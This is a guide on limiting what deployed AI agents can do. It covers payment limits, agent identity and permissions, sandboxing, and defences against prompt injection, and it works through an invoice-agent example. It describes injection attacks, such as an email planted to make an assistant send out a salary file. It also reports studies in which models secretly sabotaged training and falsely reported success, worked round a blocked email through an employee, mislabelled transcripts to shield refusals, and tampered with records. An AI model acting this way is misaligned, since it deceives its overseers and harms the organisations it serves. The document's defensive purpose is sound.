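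Risk ratings don't show how the harm would happen. A manager could correctly rate the invoice agent as high risk and never notice that it can edit bank details. IMDA therefore also recommends threat modelling, working out the specific steps an attacker could take. Khoo and colleagues object that this is very complex for developers without security training. They have a point, though they are promoting an alternative. A reasonable compromise is to sort all agents by use case, check those that can change anything against a capability register, and have security specialists work through a threat list for the few that could do serious damage.

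### How much the invoice agent could pay out

The deployer can now estimate the effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the enforced guardrails in place. Suppose the 400 daily invoices average £500, so a normal day's payments total £200,000. The payment system accepts up to £50,000 per invoice and has no daily limit. If the agent paid the maximum on all 400, it would send out £20 million, a hundred times the normal amount. The total could be even higher, because nothing in the system stops the agent after 400 payments.

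| Limits the payment system enforces | Most the agent could pay out in a day |
|---|---|
| £50,000 per invoice | £20 million on 400 payments, and more if it makes more payments |
| £2,000 per invoice | £800,000 on 400 payments, and more if it makes more payments |
| £2,000 per invoice and £250,000 a day | £250,000 |
| The same two limits, and known supplier accounts only | £250,000, all of it to known suppliers |

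Only the daily limit puts a firm ceiling on the loss. After 125 payments of £2,000, the agent reaches that limit and the payment system refuses the next payment. Together, the two limits reduce the worst-case daily loss from £20 million to £250,000. If the limits exist only in the agent's instructions, the estimate remains £20 million.

Limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Even with an average of £500, almost a quarter of the invoices could exceed £2,000 and have to wait for a person, so the deployer should look at its actual invoices before choosing a limit. The daily limit is only £50,000 above a normal day's total, and a busy month-end might reach it. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed alternatives. A finance team that has to override a limit every month will probably ask someone to remove it.

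The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision, and it needs a separate calculation. It can exceed the £250,000 daily limit if that limit resets automatically at midnight, because an automatic reset is not an independent decision. If staff compare payments with invoices only once a week, the agent could pay out £250,000 on each of five working days, or £1.25 million, before anyone checks. Having a person check the payments each morning before the limit resets would bring the figure back to £250,000 without delaying any additional invoices.

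These figures are worst cases, not forecasts. An agent that occasionally misreads a digit will never lose close to £250,000 in a day, but one that a fraudster has manipulated might. OpenAI defines both measures but gives no formula for either. They are most useful for comparing designs, and here they show that the first design could not be justified.

### What restricting the accounts adds

The two limits don't affect where the money goes. If the payment system also pays only accounts on a list of verified supplier accounts, the worst day still costs £250,000, but a stranger can't collect the money, because a payment to new bank details on a forged invoice would be refused.

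Duplicates, wrong amounts, inflated bills from a dishonest supplier and unwanted renewals can still get through. In most of these cases the money goes to a company the deployer knows and will deal with again, so the deployer can ask for a refund or deduct the sum from the next bill. Money in a fraudster's account is much harder to recover. The restriction therefore makes the possible loss less serious, even though the total is still £250,000.

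The restriction works only if the agent can't change the list. The agent in this example can edit supplier records, so it could add the fraudster's account and then pay it. The deployer needs to remove that permission and have a person confirm any new bank details with the supplier, using a phone number already on file.

### Why reading data needs its own estimate

None of these limits affects what the agent can read. Suppose the purchasing system holds bank details and contracts for 3,000 suppliers. The agent needs at most 400 records a day to pay 400 invoices, but one search might return all 3,000. The agent could then send them outside the company in one email, and the payment system would record nothing unusual.

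OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the agent sends that way, but the agent can still read sensitive records and disclose them by another permitted route. Disclosure is also hard to reverse. Leaking a price list to a competitor, for example, is harder to correct than a duplicate payment, which the supplier can return.

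The estimate for data therefore needs different units: how many records the agent can read, how sensitive they are, where it can send them, and how soon anyone would notice. Limits that work for money may work less well for data. A cap of 400 records a day would reduce each day's exposure, but a patient attacker could still collect all 3,000 in eight days. It would be better to let the agent open only the record of the supplier whose invoice it is handling. IMDA also notes that the risk increases when an agent can store sensitive data from one session to the next.

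### Ranking the risks

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Khoo and colleagues score each risk's impact and likelihood from one to five, and let each organisation set a minimum for both. In their example, the risk that the research agent obeys hostile instructions on a website scores four for impact and five for likelihood. Both scores exceed the company's minimums of three and four, so the risk needs controls.

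The minimum for likelihood is a mistake because, read literally, the rule would drop a risk with the highest possible impact if its likelihood scored only three. Likelihood is also the weaker of the two scores, because there are no failure rates to base it on. It is safer to rank risks by their worst remaining effect and how hard it is to undo, and to use likelihood only to order risks of similar severity.

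By that standard, the invoice agent's first risk is a change to a supplier's bank details, if the agent can make one, because the money is hard to recover and later checks against the altered record will pass. Bulk disclosure of contracts ranks second. An unwanted renewal ranks third because it commits the company to only one contract. A duplicate payment ranks last, though it may well be the most common error.

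IMDA reports how Dayos, which sells workplace automation, ranked the requests that reach its own IT helpdesk. For each type of request, Dayos asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The question about human review is a useful addition because an approval step gives little protection if nobody has time to do it.

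However, Dayos classes password resets and access requests as low in severity and fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor gets into the account, and a later correction can't take back what they have read. Dayos's error is easy to make because the actions themselves can be undone. A reviewer audits a sample of these requests, but only afterwards.

Some risk will remain whatever the deployer does, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate. The owner listed in the inventory should look at the figures before making that decision. If the head of accounts payable would not accept a possible loss of £250,000 in a day, the organisation has to lower the limits or give the agent less to do.

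### Changes that call for a new review

An assessment describes the agent as it was on one day. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. It also warns that a connector that can only read today may gain the ability to write after an update, and advises blocking the new action until the responsible person has reviewed it. For the invoice agent, a workable list of triggers would be:

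- a new tool, data source or permission, including one that arrives in an update;
- a new model or a new version of the harness;
- a higher payment limit, or the removal of an approval step;
- another agent or team that starts to rely on the agent's output;
- a large increase in the number of invoices;
- an incident or near miss, including one at another company with a similar agent.

Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding on them. In the procurement scenario, the other agents came to trust the first one gradually, so no single event would have prompted a review. The deployer should also set a date for the next review and hold it even if nothing seems to have changed.

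### Whether to plan for an agent with reasons of its own

The risks described so far come from mistakes, manipulation or too much zeal for the task. Researchers have also looked for agents that understand an instruction, object to it and work against it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in fictional workplaces. An auditing model played the other people and simulated the tools. In most tests, the researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model classified the results.

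In one scenario, an agent at an AI company helps with an experiment that removes certain internal representations from a model during training. The agent has objected on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posts. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the training had no real effect, and then reported success. It revealed the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

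In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result, and leadership had told it to drop the matter. An enforced guardrail blocked the model's email to outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with other companies. In this scenario, no model leaked information directly more than 3 times in 20 runs.

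When a deployer uses one model to check another, the reviewing model may share the objections of the agent it reviews, and then it is not an independent check. In one experiment, judge models read transcripts in which a model had refused an order for ethical reasons, and had to label whether that model had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls when the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. When the prompt reversed that consequence, the rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

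The study itself provides much of the evidence for the objection that these situations are contrived. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. The sabotage scenario gives the agent two months of history, a moral objection, a manager who silences it and a job with the safety checks switched off. Few invoice agents will work in such conditions. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

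Gemini hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test doesn't fully explain the sabotage. Suspicion can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In an earlier blackmail scenario, suppressing a model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent.

The objection is a good reason to ignore the percentages, which are poor evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary company, but a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. One case can't establish a rate, and an agent's motives are hard to determine even with a full record.

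A deployer should plan for such an agent, but it doesn't need to estimate the probability or set up a separate programme, because the £250,000 limit applies to this agent too. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The simulations do suggest two additions. The deployer should check an agent's account of what it did against an independent source, for example by comparing the invoice agent's reports with the bank's statements. The deployer should also include the colleagues an agent can message in the record of what it can reach, because an agent that can't take an action itself may persuade a person to take it.

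The study's fraud scenario is probably more urgent for a finance team, and the problem there is mostly that the agent obeys. A founder who is closing his company asks the agent to remove a line from the accounts that shows a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures, and Anthropic sells the model that tampered least. But the scenario requires only a dishonest user with the authority to instruct the agent, not unusual motives in the agent itself. In an accounts department that user could be the agent's owner, so someone else should have to approve any change to past records.

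## Limiting what an agent can reach

Limiting what an agent can reach is the most dependable way to make it safer. An agent can't leak a contract it can't open, even if it misreads something, follows a stranger's instructions or oversteps to finish a task. The deployer can give the agent its own identity and narrow permissions, isolate the environment it runs in, and control which tools it can use. These guardrails are enforced, so they hold whatever the model does. But the agent still needs enough access to do its job, and it can misuse that access.

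### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to company systems is to lend it an employee's login. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's login, the payment log lists the agent's payments under the clerk's name. The agent can also do everything the clerk can do, including work unrelated to invoices, and nobody can revoke its access without locking out the clerk. An agent that an employee installs on a laptop usually runs under the employee's account, so it causes the same problems, but less visibly.

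Many deployers instead use an API key, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The key doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone with a copy can present it. NIST adds that keys tend to give too much access to a service's functions, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a separate identity for each agent, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Company systems can then give each agent its own permissions and record its actions under its own name. The record should still show whom the agent was working for. OpenAI therefore treats identity as a combination of facts, including the agent's software, which copy is running and what task it is doing.

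*Agentic identity and access control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Each agent gets a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and other systems check those facts at every critical operation. If someone alters the agent, its identity stops working. However, a deployer that buys a model's output from a provider can't inspect the model, so it may have to trust the version name the provider reports. A more basic limit is that an agent manipulated by a hostile invoice still passes every identity check, because the invoice changes neither the agent's code nor its model.

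### From a task to a single payment

An identity shows which agent is asking, but not what it may do at that moment. OpenAI describes a chain in which each task gets its own token, a piece of signed data that other systems can check, and the agent's software exchanges it for narrower credentials as the work proceeds. For a £430 stationery bill, the chain might look like this:

1. An invoice arrives, and a workflow that the finance team set up opens a task. The authority comes from the team, and the sender of the invoice contributes none.
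2. The running agent proves which program it is and receives a short-lived identity.
3. An authorisation server issues a task token. It ties together the running agent, the person or system that started the task, and the purpose, which is to process this one invoice.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for a credential that can read one purchase order and expires after a few minutes.
5. When the order and the invoice match, the harness exchanges the task token again, this time for a credential to pay £430 to that supplier once.
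6. The payment system checks the credential and its own limits, then pays.

Two existing standards, SPIFFE and OAuth, cover most of this. Booth and three NIST colleagues discuss both in the agency's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. SPIFFE, which covers step 2, is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks a program before issuing one. OAuth, which covers steps 3 to 5, is a standard for issuing the tokens that grant access. If a person starts the task, OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, can establish who that person is. Many deployers will encounter OAuth anyway, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, relies on it.

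Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse for step 5. A traditional token might permit "payments", which would let the agent pay anyone. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a request specify details such as the amount and payee. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a key the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

This chain works best against theft, because a stolen credential that authorises only one £430 payment in the next five minutes is worth very little, whereas a stolen API key may work for years. It works less well against the agent itself, which can request another credential. It also takes effort to build, and an older accounting system may accept only a fixed password. In that case, OpenAI advises keeping the password in a managed store, outside the text the model reads.

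### What NIST's project offers so far

NIST has published principles, but not yet a tested design that a deployer could copy. Its concept paper, open for comments until 2 April, covered only agents inside an organisation, which excluded a supplier's agent that writes to the invoice agent. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out the ten tenets, which also cover consumer uses.

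According to Biometric Update, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project's home page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the laboratory demonstration as "planned".

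Waiting for the practice guide would be a mistake, though, because existing products support separate identities, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions, and the unfinished standards mostly concern agents that pass work to one another.

### Checking permission at every call

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. The Australian Signals Directorate defines the limits in terms of exact resources, operations and timeframes. Read-only access would have protected Summer Yue's emails, and the invoice agent does not need to edit supplier records.

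Deployers most easily overlook time limits on access. Many systems check permissions when a program starts and then reuse the result. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the permissions checked at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

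The agencies recommend that a central service approve or deny each request as it arrives. This blocks requests that rely on a permission someone has since withdrawn, but it doesn't help when a permission still in force is too broad. The service also needs to check each request against the current task. If the task is only to sort a ticket, a request to change an account should fail, even if the agent has permission to change accounts at other times.

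Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions can't be fully predicted. Nobody has a complete answer, because deployers buy agents partly to handle cases they can't predict. OpenAI suggests starting with narrow access and having the agent pause to request more when a legitimate task needs it, with any extra access set to expire. The agencies add that an agent must not be able to change its own privileges.

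NIST warns that too many access requests can cause "consent fatigue", where people click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this by sending employees login prompts until they approve one. If an employee approves forty requests a day without reading them, narrow permissions achieve little. It would be better to grant routine access automatically, task by task, and ask a person only about unusual requests.

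### The confused deputy

Suppose a clerk who is not allowed to see the directors' contracts asks an agent to summarise one. The agent has permission to open every contract, so it provides the summary. This is called a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access gets a more privileged agent to act for them. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs was another example, because the insider who made the request was not in the privileged IT group.

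The natural remedy is for the system holding the contracts to check both the clerk's and the agent's rights, and allow only what both may do. This works only if the request carries the clerk's identity, as a task token does. Checking each source separately would miss a harder case that Booth and colleagues also raise, in which an agent combines data from several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to see a list of pay grades and a list of staff birthdays and job titles, but not to learn from the two together what a particular colleague earns.

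The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario also involves a confused deputy, but there the attacker's carefully worded requests reach the agent through a compromised tool. Checking the user's rights does little, because the agent trusts the tool. If the tool had its own identity, with permission only for its own small job, the attacker could not use it to reach the payment system directly. If the agent's credential covered only the approval it was working on, a request to amend a different contract would fail. The other agents, which had come to trust the procurement agent's output, should have checked whether it had authority for each action. Even with these measures, an attacker could still wait for a task that involved amending a contract and change the amendment.

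No single measure is enough, and NIST agrees. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. Deterministic decisions follow fixed rules, so the same request gets the same answer and no model judges how persuasive it is.

Longer chains of agents are harder to protect. If one agent calls a second, which calls a payment service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential and not the limits on the original user. Permit.io, which sells access-control software, explains this in *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry those limits along the whole chain, but NIST describes it as still in development. Until it matures, deployers should probably keep chains short and let only one agent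 in each chain take consequential actions.

### Why a harness does not isolate an agent

The harness passes on every request the model makes, so it can refuse some of them, such as a command that deletes files. But this doesn't reliably confine an agent that is allowed to run scripts. The harness is an ordinary program running under an account on some machine, and any command it starts normally has that account's access. The agent can therefore write a script that deletes the files in another way, and the harness receives only a request to run a script.

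Isolation comes from the operating system, a container or a virtual machine, which can create a sandbox where a program can access only selected files and networks and can't interfere with other programs. For agents on employees' machines, NIST recommends a hardened harness and suggests a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning that a harness doesn't provide isolation by itself, because a harness can start every command inside a sandbox, which then provides the isolation. Someone still has to check that the sandbox is switched on.

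A sandbox on the company's own server doesn't necessarily keep data inside the company. If the model runs elsewhere, the harness may send whatever the agent reads to the model's provider. A sandbox can also have flaws, and it hinders an agent that needs a file or program nobody included.

Separating test systems from live ones limits the damage further. Amazon's Kiro could take down a live service because its role had access to one. In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent fixing a bug can read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it can't put the change into production. If the code contains a malicious instruction to disable a security test, the repository's rules prevent the agent from doing so. The agent may still propose a harmful fix, and the reviewer may miss it.

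The separation fails if someone copies a live password into the test system for convenience. An agent may also behave differently on a live system, as Yue found when hers moved from a small inbox to a full one. Good behaviour in testing is therefore a weak reason to give an agent live access.

### Outgoing connections

An agent that can connect to any address can send data anywhere. The usual limit is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended strict allowlists, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway, and single-use infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also told organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

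Even an invoice agent warrants strict limits, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a single permitted service. Rebuilding each agent's machine after every task would not have removed the messages they left one another, because those passed through the same service. A deployer should therefore treat every permitted destination as a possible way out and give each agent as few shared services as possible.

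An agent can also leak data through permitted destinations without any break-in. The invoice agent has to email suppliers, so it can email them the wrong contract. If an agent is allowed to use a file-sharing site, it can reach every account on that site, including an attacker's. For the invoice agent, a better rule would limit recipients to the addresses on file for the supplier concerned and block attachments by default.

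An agent that researches new suppliers needs the open web, so it can't work with a short allowlist. It is easier to limit which internal records the agent can read. If it never sees contracts or bank details, its outgoing connections matter much less, though someone then has to pass its findings to whoever has access to those records.

### Keeping credentials and logs out of reach

A model can repeat anything in the text it reads, including a password. One way to keep a password out of that text is to use a broker, a separate service that holds the password and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent's environment. The agent can use the password without seeing it. The agent can still do anything the broker allows, so the broker needs the same narrow permissions as the agent.

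NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain more access by finding orphaned credentials or exploiting vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's test agents did. Before deploying an agent, it is worth searching the folders and code it can read for old passwords and keys, and cancelling any found.

An agent can also ask for a password. MCP has a feature called elicitation for asking a person for more information during a task. NIST notes that it could be used to request login details, which MCP's documentation warns against. An employee in a hurry may type the password anyway, and the agent can then impersonate them again.

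Logs need protection because the deployer uses them to find out what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Logs are safest when the affected system writes them. For example, the bank or payment system can log each payment independently of the agent.

Protected logs can still mislead, as in the procurement scenario. They also have to record who started the task and what the task was. An investigator could then see that a contract changed during a task that had nothing to do with contracts.

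### Tools that change after approval

Each tool an agent can use adds to what it can reach, so OpenAI recommends a registry of approved tools. Each entry gives the tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. A gateway between the agents and their tools blocks anything not in the registry. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises approving specific versions and verifying them regularly, partly because attackers can publish malicious tools under names that match or resemble legitimate ones, and because some tools load new software packages while running.

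If the deployer installs the software itself, it can keep using the approved version when an update comes out. This holds back any new actions until someone has reviewed the update. That doesn't work for a connector the vendor hosts, because the vendor can change it at any time. The gateway therefore has to compare the actions the connector offers with the approved list and block any that aren't on it.

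This comparison catches only changes that the connector declares. If an existing "look up supplier" action starts sending copies of each record to a stranger, the list of actions stays the same. Network limits may stop the copies if the connector runs on the deployer's own systems, but if the vendor hosts it, the deployer depends largely on the vendor to stop them.

Two tools that are harmless separately, such as one that reads contracts and one that sends email, can be dangerous together. OpenAI wants deployers to test such combinations, but this soon becomes laborious, since ten tools make 45 pairs. A sensible start is to test every tool that reads sensitive data with every tool that can send data outside the organisation.

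A team that waits three weeks for a connector to be reviewed may download one from the internet instead. Small changes to tools that only read harmless data could go through a quick check, leaving reviewers more time for tools that can write data, make payments or send messages.

### Misuse of access the task needs

An agent with its own identity, a valid task, a sandbox and approved tools can still pay the wrong bill, because it needs access to the payment system and none of these measures checks whether a particular payment should be made. This is the most important remaining failure, and the subscription renewal is an example.

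Narrow credentials can reduce the problem if the agent doesn't set their terms. Suppose the agent requests a credential to pay £600 to the company that provides the signing software, and the authorisation server issues it because the company is an approved supplier. The chain of tokens then adds no protection, because the agent chose the payee and amount itself. If the server instead takes these details from an approved purchase order, the agent can't renew the software, because no order exists. The same design stops an agent from overpaying when it misreads £430 as £4,300.

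Checking payments against purchase orders would not stop a payment for goods that never arrived, unless the server also checked the delivery record. Many tasks have no purchase order to check against. A customer service agent may have to decide on a refund from the customer's description of what went wrong, with no other record of the right amount. Limits on reach can cap how much that agent gives away, but something else has to judge each refund.

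### Blocked work and unused permissions

Every limit will eventually block something legitimate. An employee whose approved agent can't open a file may give it to a personal agent on a private account, where none of the company's guardrails apply. NIST says that in consumer products the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", and the same is surely true of agents used by employees with a deadline. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

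An agent blocked by a limit needs a clear answer and a permitted next step, such as handing an invoice to a person. Otherwise, it may look for a way round the limit.

The available figures are weak evidence of how well organisations limit their agents. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a 2026 analysis by Kiteworks, in which 63 per cent of organisations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act, and 55 per cent could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. Both companies sell products in this area, and Zuplo tells readers to treat the numbers as vendor figures. The figures also come from survey answers, so they don't measure how much unnecessary access agents have.

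A deployer can measure how much of its agents' access goes unused by comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it has used over the past three months. If an invoice agent holds 40 permissions and has used 6, the deployer can probably remove most of the other 34. A few may be needed for rare work, such as closing the accounts at year-end, so the agent's owner should review the list first. The deployer can grant those few when the work is due and let them expire afterwards.

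## Keeping untrusted content from directing the agent

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to use its permissions, even if it has only those its work requires. For example, an AI assistant might read a sales manager's incoming email and need permission to search her private files and send messages. A customer called Dana asks by email when her order will arrive, and the manager tells the assistant to send Dana the information she wants. But a criminal who has taken over Dana's account has added a passage to the email telling the assistant to find the company's salary file and send it to another address.

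### Why a model confuses data with instructions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. That separation isn't available with a language model, which receives the manager's request, Dana's email and any search results as one text.

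Developers train models to give a user's request priority over text in a document, but the training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it. A model also often can't tell from the wording alone whether it should act on a request. An email might contain "please send me the delivery date" and "please send the salary file", and the assistant should act on only the first, because the sender is allowed to ask for the date but not the file. The email doesn't reveal those permissions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

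### Filters and warnings

The easiest defences to add change what the agent reads. Spotlighting marks outside content as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after that content. A detector is a separate model that checks a tool's output for planted instructions before the agent receives it. All three are advisory because they depend on a model's judgement.

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messaging, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each attack case adds an attacker's request to the content the agent reads for one of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks. Fixed checks of the simulated accounts and mailboxes then show what the agent did, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

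Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran the benchmark with GPT-4.1, an older model. Without a defence, 47.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 44.6 per cent with sandwiching and 49.2 per cent with spotlighting, but each configuration ran only once, so these small differences mean little. The detector reduced the rate to 9.5 per cent. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 82.7 to 40.1 per cent, perhaps because ordinary business text contains many sentences that look like instructions.

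Those attacks used fixed wording. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) warn that fixed attacks give a false sense of security, because a real attacker adjusts to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 52.4 per cent of these attacks succeeded without a defence, 46.8 per cent against spotlighting, 36.3 per cent against sandwiching and 15.4 per cent against the detector. The attacking model's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked, so someone who knew the defence could probably do better.

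Warnings take almost no effort to add and may stop a careless attacker, so a deployer may as well use them. They don't justify giving the agent any extra access.

### Attack rates for recent models

Some newer models resist fixed attacks far better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 1.5 per cent of cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1. However, Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 28.3 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B, a recent open-weight model, on the original AgentDojo benchmark.

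The zero for GPT-5.5 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent on these attacks, and is weak evidence about others. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as general robustness, and cite a large public competition in which attackers found ways past every frontier model tested. Fable 5's result is hard to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack. It may have associated the benchmark with hacking. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell for only 2.1 per cent of attacks, but completed only 27.8 per cent of ordinary tasks.

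Attackers can also try repeatedly, since sending another email costs nothing. If every attempt had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, 50 emails would give the attacker a 53 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an agent that resists one version may resist similar ones.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Structural defences are built on the assumption that some planted instruction will eventually fool a model, so they limit what can happen when one does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict standard under which untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that approach this standard to different degrees.

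In the plan-then-execute design, the assistant writes its plan from the manager's request alone, before it opens Dana's email:

1. Read Dana's latest email.
2. Search the order files for what she asks about.
3. Send a reply to Dana.

The harness then allows only these steps. The planted passage can't make the assistant write to another address, because the plan contains no such message, but it can still affect what goes into each step. If the search tool covers all the manager's files, the passage may lead the assistant to search for salaries and include them in the reply, which goes to an account the criminal controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out this weakness for email assistants.

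They expect a fixed plan to make such an assistant only slightly less useful, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on other people's emails. That is reasonable for a request like "send Dana the delivery date", but less convincing for "go through my inbox and deal with whatever needs doing", where the manager wants the assistant to choose its actions based on the emails.

Defences against attacks can greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in which the agent discovers the next step as it works. Its creators' tests included Progent, a defence in which a language model turns the user's request into rules about permitted tool calls. Hempel and colleagues report that Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.3 to 6.7 per cent.

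The action-selector design is even stricter, because the model only picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results. Text planted in the order files therefore can't influence it. The model could send Dana a link to a tracking page, but it couldn't answer a question that required reading those files.

Context minimisation protects against a hostile user rather than a hostile document. A customer might ask a sales chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words, so they can't affect how the model writes up the result.

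### A reader without tools

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and never sees untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. In the example, the quarantined model would read Dana's email and return her order number, and the harness would accept only eight digits. The planted passage may still fool the quarantined model, but the model couldn't pass on an instruction to send the salary file in eight digits.

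A value can fit the restricted format and still be wrong. The criminal could supply another customer's order number and learn when that customer's goods will arrive. The order system should also check that the order belongs to Dana.

The same idea works for large batches of files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "map-reduce" design in which an agent collects a month's invoices by giving each file to a separate reader, which returns only whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself misclassified, but it can't affect how the agent treats the others.

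However, much email work, such as answering a complaint, requires several written sentences rather than a number or a yes. Willison's solution is for ordinary software to store the quarantined model's text under a label such as "draft". The privileged model can then instruct the software to send "draft" to Dana without reading the text. This keeps planted text away from the model that chooses the actions, but the draft may still be wrong or malicious. If the quarantined model also had the salary file, the draft could contain salaries.

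### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a check on the data itself. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design code-then-execute.
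2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. Where the program needs to understand a document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
4. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

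Suppose only the manager and the personnel department may read the salary file. Any draft that uses the file carries the same restriction, so the policy blocks the assistant from sending the draft to Dana. A policy can also block messages to an address that came from an email. That would stop the criminal, but it would also stop the assistant from copying in a new colleague when a genuine customer asks.

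Cardei and colleagues built a system that applies a policy while the model generates its output. When the policy was accurate, no attack succeeded, even when attackers adapted. The protection therefore depends on writing an accurate policy for each task, which remains difficult. The system also requires control over how a diffusion language model generates text, so most deployers can't use it.

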